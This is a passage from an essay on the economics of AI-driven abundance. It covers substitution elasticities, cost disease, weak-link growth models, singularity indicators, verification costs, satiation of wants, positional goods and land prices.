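Americans spend most of their money on things other than manufactured goods. In a mailing-list post, Hanson (2000) pointed out that manufacturing made up less than 18 per cent of American output, and that people probably spent much less than that on designing manufactured goods. He concluded that even if manufacturing and design both became free, people would still be paying for more than 70 per cent of what they bought. He left out powerful AI and machines that could build skyscrapers and bridges, because he thought the early stages of nanotechnology were easier to predict. His estimate therefore applies to self-replicating factories without general AI.

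Manufacturing's share has since fallen to 9.7 per cent, or $3.2 trillion a year, in the second quarter of 2026, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Facts About Manufacturing*. Even so, ALFRED's *Real Value Added by Industry* shows from official figures that factories' real output had risen by 1.8 per cent in a year. Farming, mining, construction and manufacturing together made up only 20.6 per cent of American output in early 2005, according to FRED's *Value Added by Industry*.

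These figures measure what Americans produce rather than what they buy. Households also buy imports, so if factories everywhere made goods for free, households would save more than 9.7 per cent. Hanson's 18 per cent is still a reasonable round number for a calculation.

### What free goods would be worth

Suppose a household spends $18 of every $100 on manufactured goods, and these become free. If it wants everything in fixed proportions, it will spread the spare $18 over the things it still pays for. It can then afford about 1.22 times as much of everything (100/82).

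Most households would also change what they buy. A family with free kitchen equipment might cook more and eat out less, using free goods in place of a service that still costs money. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily buyers replace one good with another when relative prices change. At σ = 0, they buy the goods in fixed proportions. When σ is between zero and one, the goods are complements, meaning that people buy more of whatever becomes cheaper but spend less on it in total.

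A standard formula for the cost of a given standard of living is

*P* = [*s* × *p*^(1 − σ) + (1 − *s*) × *q*^(1 − σ)]^(1/(1 − σ))

where *p* is the price of manufactured goods, *q* the price of everything else, and *s* the share of spending that goes on manufactured goods at the start, when both prices are 1. If σ is below one, the first term vanishes as *p* falls to zero, and the cost of living falls to (1 − *s*)^(1/(1 − σ)). A household with the same money income is then better off by a factor of

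(1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Share of spending that becomes free | Real income at σ = 0 | Real income at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 1.11 times | 1.23 times |
| 18% | 1.22 times | 1.49 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The range of goods that become cheap matters far more than how cheap they become. At σ = 0, cutting the price of manufactured goods by 90 per cent would raise real income by 19 per cent, and making them free would add only another 3 percentage points. Finding a way to make housing, health care and education cheap would therefore matter much more than cutting the price of a nanofactory's products from a dollar a kilogram to ten cents.

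The gain has no upper limit if σ is one or more. If σ is exactly one, people always spend 18 per cent of their income on manufactured goods, so each halving of the price raises real income by about 13 per cent, and the price can keep halving. If σ is above one, people could in principle live on manufactured goods alone, and would shift their spending towards them as the price fell. If σ is below one, the gain is limited because everybody also needs some of the other things, and a given income buys a limited amount of those.

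The result is very sensitive to σ when σ is close to one. At σ = 0.9, free manufacturing would make people about seven times as well off. The formula assumes that σ stays the same all the way down to a price of zero, although economists can estimate it only from much smaller price changes. It also assumes that people who used to make the free goods find other work at the same pay.

### Baumol's cost disease

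In the 1960s, the American economist William Baumol described how goods and services become relatively more expensive when productivity rises only in other parts of the economy. Suppose an hour's work produces either a chair or a haircut, and each costs $20. Then better machines let a worker make ten chairs an hour. At the same hourly wage, a chair now costs $2 and a haircut still costs $20, so a haircut costs as much as ten chairs instead of one. Barbers work as they did before, but their shop has to match the chair factory's wages or lose its staff.

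A customer who still buys one chair for every haircut now spends 91 per cent of the total on haircuts, up from half, so further improvements in chair-making can save that customer very little. Economists call this the cost disease, but it makes nobody poorer, because a haircut still costs an hour's wages and has become more expensive only relative to chairs.

Cost disease also makes a sector's falling share of spending hard to interpret. Manufacturing might shrink as a share of the economy because factories have failed, or because they have become so productive that their products cost little. An economy could reach post-scarcity in furniture, clothes and appliances while nearly all its spending went on other things.

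Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for Baumol's cost disease in American spending on 89 categories of goods and services between 1929 and 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which suggests that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below one. This slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. The share spent on information technology instead rose as its prices fell, but the statistical evidence that buyers respond so strongly to its price was inconsistent.

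### Weak links in production

The same reasoning applies to the tasks that go into making a product. The economist Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts his explanation that production is like a chain with weak links. A faulty seal can destroy a space shuttle even if its engines are excellent, and faster computers do little for a firm whose staff still have to decide what to compute.

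Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. They found that a few hard-to-automate tasks could hold back growth, but that growth could become explosive if AI did all the work of producing both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti quantify the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They set σ between tasks at 0.3, partly because studies of how easily machines replace workers nearly always find values below one.

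They also note that the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computing power became cheaper faster than firms found uses for it, as one would expect if σ is below one.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if machines did certain work with unlimited productivity while the amount of all other work stayed the same. The gain is (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ)), which is smaller than in the household formula because no people or equipment move from the automated work to the rest. If they did, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − *s*). The table compares the two cases at σ = 0.3.

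| Work that becomes free | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone freed moves |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| All mental work, about a third | 1.19 times | 1.78 times |
| 95% of all work | 3.6 times | 72 times |

Jones and Tonetti report only the middle column, and put the gain from free mental work at 18 per cent. Their argument depends heavily on the assumption that nobody moves to other work, which is reasonable for a year or two but not for a generation. Accountants cannot quickly become electricians, but many could retrain, and school-leavers could choose different occupations. Binder's argument about incomplete automation also relies on people moving to other work. The right-hand column is an upper limit, since some of the freed people and equipment would never suit the remaining work.

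Their longer simulations do let AI take over more tasks each year, and let it speed up research. The results depend mainly on how fast machines improve compared with workers:

- If machines' lead grows by 3.6 per cent a year, as it has across American business since 1950, economic growth rises only to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant.
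- If the lead grows by 9.5 per cent a year, as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

A model that predicts infinite income no longer describes a real economy. The second case still shows that weak links delay explosive growth but don't prevent it, if machines eventually replace all of them. If 3 per cent of tasks are never automated, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

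Their history of automation is less certain than these figures make it seem. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, the minimum estimate of machines' lead across all business drops from 3.6 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent. Their broad conclusion is more plausible. They find that most productivity growth since 1950 came from using machines for more tasks, rather than from better machines for tasks already automated.

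Critics mostly accept the logic but dispute the speed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because its author expects automation to arrive earlier than Jones does. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks. Shulman's objection to judging general AI by past computers also applies here, so even forecasts based on the computer industry's history might be too cautious.

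### Looking for the start of an explosion

To tell whether such an explosion has begun, Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as a point after which computing and AI push growth up ever faster, with 20 per cent a year as the threshold. In his model, this requires an elasticity of substitution (σ) above one between computers and other inputs to production. If σ is 1.25 and computers improve by 10 per cent a year, growth accelerates sharply after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

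He checked six signs against American data, most of it ending around 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates three of them every month, along with some of its own, in *Tracking the economic singularity*. The lab dropped the other three because they are hard to measure or could support either conclusion.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
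| Capital readily replaces labour (σ above one) | Unclear | Dropped |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, slowly | Yes, on its earlier trend |
| Capital is growing faster than output | No | Dropped |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly | Yes, mostly mild evidence |
| Official figures are missing rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped |

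Nordhaus extrapolated the two rising trends and found that they would take roughly a century to reach the levels in his model. He concluded that the singularity was not near. The trends are good evidence that it had not begun by 2015, but weak evidence about when it might, because a slow trend in the use of ordinary computers cannot reveal when somebody will build general AI.

The Stanford lab finds "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Of its 12 indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence and two give strong evidence. Both strong indicators continue upward trends that began before the current AI boom, and the lab counts a persistent trend as evidence even if it has not steepened.

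One of the lab's own indicators, which bears directly on self-replicating machines, measures the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers across the whole supply chain. If the share for chairs reached 100 per cent, no one would earn wages at any stage from forestry to retail. The highest share for any industry has stayed flat and is below its peak from earlier this century. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly. Robots and AI have therefore not yet begun to move production towards machines making machines without human labour.

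Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, sees stronger signs of change. Fortune reported his estimate that American productivity rose about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, because output grew while employers added few jobs. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* objects that this resembles 2009, when productivity rose because people worked fewer hours. In the 1990s, rising output led the boom. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman judged the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

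These figures fit the weak-links argument, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that AI cannot yet do most jobs from start to finish. They provide little evidence about what would happen if it could.

### Checking and liability

In Restrepo's model, general AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work. Any bottleneck that remains must therefore be work that people do not trust or do not want a machine to do.

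Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect trust to be the main constraint. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and AI learns from more data. They argue that the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on the time and experience of human experts. This would explain why people first adopted AI for conversation, pictures and short pieces of code, which they can judge in seconds, rather than for work like designing a dam, which takes far longer to judge.

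Catalini and colleagues also expect human checkers to become rarer. Experts learn by doing routine work when they are young, and AI takes over that work first. Senior staff also help train their own replacements by recording how they make decisions.

Using AI to check AI may give false confidence. Suppose one AI design in 100 has a serious fault, and an independent checker misses one fault in ten. One design in 1,000 then reaches customers with a serious fault. But if the checker has the same blind spots as the designer, it may miss every fault, leaving the true figure at one in 100 while everybody believes it is one in 1,000.

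If checking is expensive, Catalini and colleagues think many firms would skip it, because they would keep the savings while other people suffered much of the harm. Goods could then be cheap and plentiful but unsafe. Prices would stay high where the law or customers required a human expert, or a company willing to pay for any damage.

Accepting liability takes money, but it does not necessarily require a person to inspect each job. Motor insurers set premiums from past accidents without watching their customers drive. If unattended AI caused $1 million of damage once in every 100,000 jobs, the expected cost would be $10 a job, and an insurer could offer cover for somewhat more. People could also check a random sample of the work, or use checking methods that do not miss the same errors as the AI.

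This answer works best for common jobs whose faults soon appear. An insurer has little data when failures are rare and catastrophic, as with dams, or take years to show, as with some medicines. Each new AI model may also behave differently from the one that produced the good record. Checking will therefore probably become cheap for most consumer goods long before it does for dams and drugs.

### Work that people want from a person

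The economist Alex Imas looks instead at what customers want. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he defined the "relational sector" as goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having been involved. Better AI could not directly supply that human involvement, even if a machine could play the piano perfectly.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses Starbucks as an example. Making coffee is easy to automate, and the company tried to run its shops with more machines and fewer staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. But it also brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats, so its experience does not show how much customers valued the baristas themselves.

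Imas's wider argument is that people want different things as they get richer. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and under 2 per cent do now. Imas cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors to this effect of rising incomes, and the rest to changing prices. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. If AI made everyone richer by making goods cheap, Imas expects spending to shift towards services like these.

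In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21 per cent more. The result suggests that people see AI's work as easy to reproduce even when only one copy exists. But because the experiment concerned exclusive art, it gives little indication of whether a patient would pay extra for a human nurse.

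Philip Trammell, an economist who works on the Stanford tracker, replied to Imas by looking further back in history. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than their ancestors were then. Yet people today spend almost none of their income on human performers, mostly because inventors kept creating new things to buy. Today's rich are therefore a poor guide to what everyone would buy in a much richer future with many more products.

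Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall and claims only that the relational sector will remain substantial. He notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But many of those jobs exist because machines cannot yet do them. For example, a patient may want a human nurse for company, or only because no robot can reliably find a vein.

Human attention would stay limited even in a very rich society. On average, people cannot receive more hours of one-to-one service than they give. If each adult spent 20 hours a week teaching, nursing or cooking for somebody else, adults would receive an average of 20 hours each, whatever machines could make. A few people could have a large personal staff only if others received less attention than they gave.

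Everything else can still become abundant under this limit. If the services people insist on getting from a human account for 10 per cent of today's spending, and all the rest becomes free, the household formula gives a 10-fold to 100-fold rise in real income. If they account for half, the rise is only twofold to fourfold. The gain therefore depends heavily on how strongly people prefer human services, which nobody has measured under the right conditions.

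Defenders of abundance can reply that people will distrust machines less as the machines build a good record, and that their tastes will change too. Many people now prefer a cash machine to a bank clerk. To test this, researchers would have to compare human and AI services where the AI is equally good and much cheaper. They would first confirm that the quality is equal with a trial in which customers do not know which service they are getting. They would then run a second trial, with honest labels and real prices, to measure how much customers will pay for a person. They would have to repeat the second trial over many years, as customers became richer and more used to AI.

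The most useful evidence on whether checking will remain a constraint would be the hours of human review each job needs and the premiums insurers charge to cover unreviewed work. If both kept falling, for difficult jobs as well as easy ones, the constraint would be temporary. Economic growth would be a much slower test, because in Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on past automation, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never automates the last 3 per cent of tasks grow at almost the same rate for 75 years.

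## Whether people would ever have enough

People will still have to choose between goods if their wants grow as fast as machines' productivity. The fourth step of the abundance argument, that people can have the goods they want once prices are low enough, therefore depends on demand as well as production.

Keynes made the classic case that demand has a limit. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon, in the sense that they would rather put any further effort into something other than earning. Someone can have enough in this sense and still want a bigger house, as long as he wants free time more. Keynes thought people might never satisfy their relative needs, which rise with the general standard of living.

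### The fifteen-hour week

Working hours are the obvious test of Keynes's view. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, compared the forecast with what happened in Britain.

| | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes's forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person (1931 = 100) | 100 | 515 | 400 to 800 |
| Men's paid work, hours a year | 2,500 | 1,840 | 780 |

Incomes reached the level Keynes predicted two decades early, but men's hours had fallen by only about a quarter. Epstein and Kimball (2021) found in *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work* that consumption per person more than tripled between 1960 and 2019 in a large group of rich countries. Over the same period, hours of work per person rose by 13 per cent in the United States and fell by 15 per cent in the others.

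Working hours are still falling over the long run. Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, estimate that they fall by a little under 0.5 per cent a year across countries and through history, except in the post-war United States. According to JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), Japanese workers averaged 2,093 hours in 1985 and 1,617 in 2024, while the American average fell only from 1,882 to 1,796. British workers averaged 1,512 hours in 2024. At the long-run rate, they would reach Keynes's 780 hours in about 140 years.

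Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week looks better over a whole lifetime. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old man could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011, mainly because people live longer. Paid work fell from 38.5 to 22.8 per cent of his expected waking hours. His time for leisure and housework together rose by 58 per cent, slightly more than the 53 per cent that Crafts derives from a fifteen-hour week and 1930s forecasts of life expectancy. Leisure alone rose by about 42 per cent, less than the 56.5 per cent that Keynes would probably have expected, because men now do more housework. The comparison for leisure alone is rough, since Crafts had to guess how much housework men did in 1931.

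People also work so much before retirement partly because they have to save for a longer one. Epstein and Kimball emphasise that jobs have become more pleasant, and the alternative explanations they list include new products and the wish to keep up with others. The psychologist Christopher Hsee thinks many people earn more than is good for them, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013). Long hours are weak evidence that people still want more goods, unless people work them to buy new products or keep up with others.

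Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* blames inequality instead, arguing that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s. That may explain why many workers did not cut their hours, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the well-off did not cut theirs either. Highly educated British men did 332 minutes of paid work a day in 2014, up from 320 in 1974, according to time diaries that Crafts reports.

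General AI would make working hours a much less useful test of whether people have enough. Today, people who want more goods usually have to give up free time to earn them. If machines did the work, people could have both, so a short working week would no longer show that they didn't want more goods. We would instead need to know how much people would take if getting it required no effort.

### How much money people want

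Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would need for an absolutely ideal life, leaving aside how to get it. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Between 8 and 39 per cent of people, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get.

These answers suggest that most people's wants are finite but large. $10 million invested at 4 per cent would pay $400,000 a year. An economy would have to grow enormously before everyone had that much, and people who reached $10 million might then want $20 million.

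The economist Richard Easterlin thought that wants rise in this way. He used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten desirable things, including a holiday home, a second car and travel, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that as their incomes rose, people kept wanting about two more of these things than they had. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, objects that Easterlin used selected parts of the data and sometimes used people's education in place of their actual income. When Bain and Bongiorno analysed every participant's answers, people with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants, and many had none.

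A list of ten goods can't settle whether people would ever have enough, because someone who owns all ten may want things that aren't on it. Bain therefore also looked at broader questions in the same surveys, and found that only about half of people wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. He adds that a journal editor who rejected the work told him that hardly any economists believe wants are literally unlimited. But economists can doubt post-scarcity without believing that, as long as they think people would want more than machines could supply.

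Researchers also cannot survey people about products that nobody has invented. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is the horse. A family there gets much less from its tenth horse than from its first, but it might work hard for a piano or a refrigerator. A local economist who knew only of horses might conclude that people would soon have all they wanted. In an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that economists who overlook new products overestimate how much growth will turn people away from consumption.

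General AI would probably speed up invention, so new wants might appear as fast as people satisfied the old ones. This would threaten abundance only if the new products used a lot of resources. Millions of new songs and games would use very little energy or material, but widespread demand for private space stations would use a great deal.

### Drexler and Hanson on "enough"

Drexler argued in his 2013 book *Radical Abundance* that abundance would reduce competition between countries. He reasoned that nobody has a vital interest in a resource that is no longer scarce, and that a country able to make what it needs at home has little reason to compete for export markets. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, called this wishful thinking. He said most economists long ago gave up the idea that people will stop wanting more once they have "enough". He also argued that people and nations with less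 energy, fewer raw materials or worse designs would still be poor by comparison and would struggle to catch up.

Drexler gave a better reply in a later essay, AI Prospects' *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The argument does not require anyone to be satisfied, only that each extra unit of wealth be worth less than the one before. Suppose two countries each hold half of the world's resources and value their wealth by its logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same. Both expect total resources to grow, and each can settle for half of the new total or try to seize 90 per cent of it.

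| Growth in total resources | Gain from keeping half | Gain from taking 90% | First gain as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41% |
| 2 times | 0.69 | 1.28 | 54% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92% |

Drexler's examples are growth of 1.5 times and 1,000 times. The last column also shows the chance of success above which a grab is worthwhile, if failure would leave the country with only what it has today. That threshold is 41 per cent when resources grow by half. It rises to 92 per cent when they grow a thousandfold, because sharing would already give the country nearly everything it could want.

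This is a good argument for peace between countries that could lose a war, but it is weaker for a country certain to win, which would gain 0.59 from taking the larger share however much resources grew. AI Prospects answers that real people care less about doubling a vast fortune than about doubling an ordinary income. The argument also requires countries to foresee the whole expansion and treat it as one decision. If production doubled every year and they made a new decision each time, the second row of the table would always apply, and a 54 per cent chance of winning would be enough to make fighting worthwhile.

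Hanson's objection still holds as a claim about how hard people would work. A rich family can work hard to become richer without fighting anybody, and Drexler offers it no reason to stop. He also concedes that the desire for status somewhat limits his argument and that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He has therefore shown that plenty could make conflict less attractive, but not that it would make people content.

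### When light became cheap

How people behave when a good becomes cheap is better evidence than what they tell a survey. Economists call the rise in use that follows a fall in price "rebound". Artificial light is an unusually well-documented case. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) traces its price and use in Britain over three centuries. Light is measured here in lumen-hours, and a wax candle gives about 13 per hour. The fourth column shows spending, which is price multiplied by use. All prices are in pounds of the year 2000.

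| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours used per person | Spending per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £33 | 0.2% |

In 1800, the average person in Britain used as much light in a year as one candle gives in 85 hours. By 2000, they used as much as two 60-watt bulbs give burning day and night. The price of light had fallen more than 3,000-fold, and Britain's total use had risen about 40,000-fold, partly because the population had grown.

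During the nineteenth century, the price of light fell 32-fold and people spent seven times as much on it. During the twentieth, the price fell another hundredfold and spending fell by about half. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that in the 1860s a 10 per cent fall in price led people to use 17 per cent more light, which would raise spending by about 5 per cent. For most of the twentieth century, the same fall led people to use only 4 to 8 per cent more, so spending went down.

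Fouquet and Pearson suggest that gas and kerosene lamps made it practical to work, study and socialise after dark, so people found many new uses for light. Once these activities were part of ordinary life, brighter rooms added less. Rising incomes also came to have less effect on how much light people used. In the 1890s, a 10 per cent rise in income led to about 35 per cent more use, but by 2000 it led to only about 3 per cent more. The nineteenth-century estimates are rough. Fouquet and Pearson extrapolated early national gas use from London's, and left out some mid-century income results that made no sense.

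Other studies that Fouquet and Pearson cite also find more rebound among people who have little. Researchers usually measure rebound as the share of an efficient device's energy savings that people cancel by using it more. One review put this at 5 to 20 per cent for household lighting, while the estimate for poor households in rural India in the 1990s was 50 to 200 per cent. Anything above 100 per cent means that people use more energy than they did before the improvement. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that better steam engines would likewise lead Britain to burn more coal.

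The history of lighting therefore supports both sides of the argument. Light became too cheap for most British households to think about, and spending on it fell as a share of income. But a 32-fold fall in price was not enough to cause either change. Computing for AI may be at a similar stage to gaslight in the 1850s, since Anthropic's computing bill keeps rising even though AI work is becoming much cheaper.

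### Song's condition for abundance

If people use more of a good as it becomes cheaper, its price alone cannot show whether it has become abundant. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) proposes looking at total spending on the good (price multiplied by quantity). His model has one good that machines make ever more efficiently, such as chairs, one good in fixed supply, such as plots on a headland, and one general resource, such as energy. Land is the most important real example of a good in fixed supply.

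The model works as follows:

1. Firms make chairs out of energy. Better automation reduces the energy needed for each chair, and competition brings the price down to that amount. All prices are in units of energy.
2. People own the energy and the plots. They use this wealth to buy chairs, plots and energy for their own use, such as heating.
3. After buying chairs, they divide the rest of their spending between plots and energy in a fixed ratio.
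4. The energy they have left for themselves is whatever the chair factories did not use. Spending on plots is therefore a fixed multiple of that remainder.

In symbols,

*p* × *S* = *b* × (*M* − *q* × *X*)

where *p* is the price of a plot, *S* the number of plots, *M* the total supply of energy, *q* the price of a chair and *X* the number of chairs. The ratio *b* is what people spend on plots for each unit that they spend on energy for themselves.

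Suppose there are 100 units of energy and 10 plots, and *b* is 1. At first a chair costs 1 unit and people buy 50. Then automation cuts the price to a tenth of a unit. The new price of a plot depends on how many more chairs people want.

| Demand for chairs | Price of a chair | Chairs bought | Energy spent on chairs | Energy left | Price of a plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
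| Responds weakly | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| Responds proportionally | 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Responds strongly | 0.1 | 750 | 75 | 25 | 2.5 |

If the price of chairs falls to a tenth and people buy fewer than ten times as many, they save energy on chairs and use part of the savings to bid for plots, so plots become more expensive. If they buy ten times as many, they save nothing and the price of a plot stays the same. If they buy fifteen times as many, chair factories take energy away from everything else, so people have less to offer for plots and the price of a plot falls.

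The proportional case explains why Song requires total spending on chairs to approach zero. However cheap each chair became, the factories would still use half of all the energy, and nobody could use that energy for heating. People stop having to choose between chairs and other things only when spending on chairs approaches zero, because they can then have all the chairs they want and give up almost nothing else.

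Song's condition is too strict as a measure of living standards. In the proportional case, people have ten times as many chairs and no less of anything else, so they are better off even though Song would not call chairs abundant. In a growing economy, the share of income spent on a good is also more informative than the amount. Britons spent nearly four times as much on light in 2000 as in 1800, but it took up a much smaller share of their income.

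Song finds that the outcome depends on how quickly people tire of the automated good. If having 1 per cent more chairs reduces the value of another chair by more than 1 per cent, demand responds weakly and plots become more expensive; if the reduction is smaller, demand responds strongly. The price of plots also has a ceiling, which is 10 in the example, because at that price people would be spending nothing on chairs and would have all 100 units of energy left for plots. So the model does not support the fear that cheap goods must raise the price of land without limit.

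Song tested his results on simulated economies, not real data, which can check the mathematics but cannot show which of the three outcomes to expect. The history of light looks like the strong case in the nineteenth century and the weak case in the twentieth. Nordhaus's study of American spending is somewhat more general evidence for the weak case, because the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending.

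Several of Song's assumptions matter for the result:

- Firms compete until price equals cost, so no firm controls the only design for a chair.
- Chairs are rival goods. The model does not cover software or songs.
- The supply of plots is fixed. If high prices led people to build on stilts or move inland, plots would become less expensive.
- The total supply of energy is fixed too. Self-replicating machines could build power stations, which would raise the ceiling on the price of a plot.
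- Everybody divides the rest of his or her spending between plots and energy in the same ratio, however rich he or she becomes. In reality, people might spend a growing share on plots.
- People have no wages, only what they own. The model therefore describes an economy that is already fully automated better than it describes the transition.
- Nobody cares what other people have.

Song acknowledges that the last assumption leaves out a lot. People with every chair they could use might keep competing if they wanted more than their neighbours had, as Keynes expected of relative needs.

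### Goods that cannot be mass-produced

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. A positional good is valuable for the rank it gives, or because few other people have it, so not everyone can have one. Examples include the best house in town, a place at the most selective university, and a senior job.

Making more of a positional good does not satisfy the demand for it, because rank is relative. A town can build a thousand larger houses, but only one will be the largest. If every job applicant gets a degree, the degree stops distinguishing any of them, and employers start asking for a second one. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

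Cheap goods can make competition more tiring. Suppose that 20 children want 10 places at a school, and the places go to those with the highest marks. Today only some families can afford tutors. If AI made excellent tutoring free, all 20 children might have it, and the school would still reject 10. The children could then get ahead only by studying longer, so they would compete using their free time instead of their parents' money.

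Surveys suggest that many people care about rank. In a 1998 study, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half of their possible income to be ahead. Far fewer made the equivalent choice about holidays, which suggests that people care about rank much more for some things than for others.

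Hypothetical choices have no real consequences, so evidence from people's lives is more convincing. The economist Erzo Luttmer found in 2005 that Americans reported being less happy when their neighbours earned more, even if their own income was the same. The effect was about as large as that of a similar cut in their own income. Other differences between rich and poor neighbourhoods could explain part of this, but they can't explain the results of an experiment that David Card and colleagues published in 2012. They told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' pay. Those who earned less than the typical colleague became less satisfied with their pay and their jobs, while those who earned more became no more satisfied.

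People care about more than rank. Half of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents preferred the higher income, and a patient with an infection wants antibiotics whether or not his neighbour has them. The evidence comes from societies where money buys security, and people might care less about pay if they could not fall into poverty. Still, the evidence supports Keynes's view that raising everyone's income would leave some wants unmet.

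Businesses could also create new positional goods on purpose. Catalini and colleagues expect that as AI meets more needs, people will pay more for status and artificial scarcity. They think proof of a human maker could become a Veblen good, which people want more because it is expensive. A nanofactory could copy a handmade vase perfectly, but the copy would lack the potter's signature or carry a forged one.

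### Many ladders instead of one

A common reply is that people don't all have to compete for the same rank. An average earner may be the best baker in the village, the second-best chess player in the county or the leading expert on a particular kind of beetle. People can invent any number of such rankings, so in principle a town of 10,000 people could have 10,000 contests, each with a different winner.

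The results on neighbours and colleagues give this reply some support, because they suggest that people compare themselves more with a few others around them than with the whole world. Being the best member of a small club may therefore be enough to make someone feel successful. Many of these contests also use few resources. A chess club needs some boards and a room, so an economy could supply far more chess clubs than anyone wanted. AI Prospects also points out that if total wealth is large enough, everybody can have a high standard of living even when wealth is very unequal. People could be dissatisfied with their rank and still have all the food, clothes and furniture they could use.

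But inventing a contest does not guarantee that anyone will care who wins it. Part of the pleasure of being first is that other people notice, and their attention is limited. If each of the 10,000 contests had one winner and no audience, most winners would probably get little satisfaction from winning. People also can't always choose whom to compare themselves with. The University of California employees presumably had hobbies, but learning their colleagues' pay still made some of them unhappy.

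Separate rankings work best for prestige, which a club can create for itself. They help less with houses, school places and political offices, because members of every club compete for a limited number of them. If a champion baker and a champion chess player wanted the same house on the headland, they would still have to bid against each other for it.

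## Limits set by land, energy, heat and population

A house on a headland is expensive because of its location, which no machine can duplicate. Self-replicating machines also need energy and raw materials, and they give off heat. People have to share whatever the machines produce. Some of these limits already matter, while others are far above the current scale of human activity.

### Land

The price of a plot depends largely on its location. Suppose two identical houses stand on identical plots, one ten minutes from an office and the other an hour away. The nearer house saves a commuter 100 minutes a day, or about 370 hours over 220 working days. Someone who values that time at $20 an hour would pay up to about $7,300 more a year to live there. Cheaper building does not reduce this advantage, which economists call location value.

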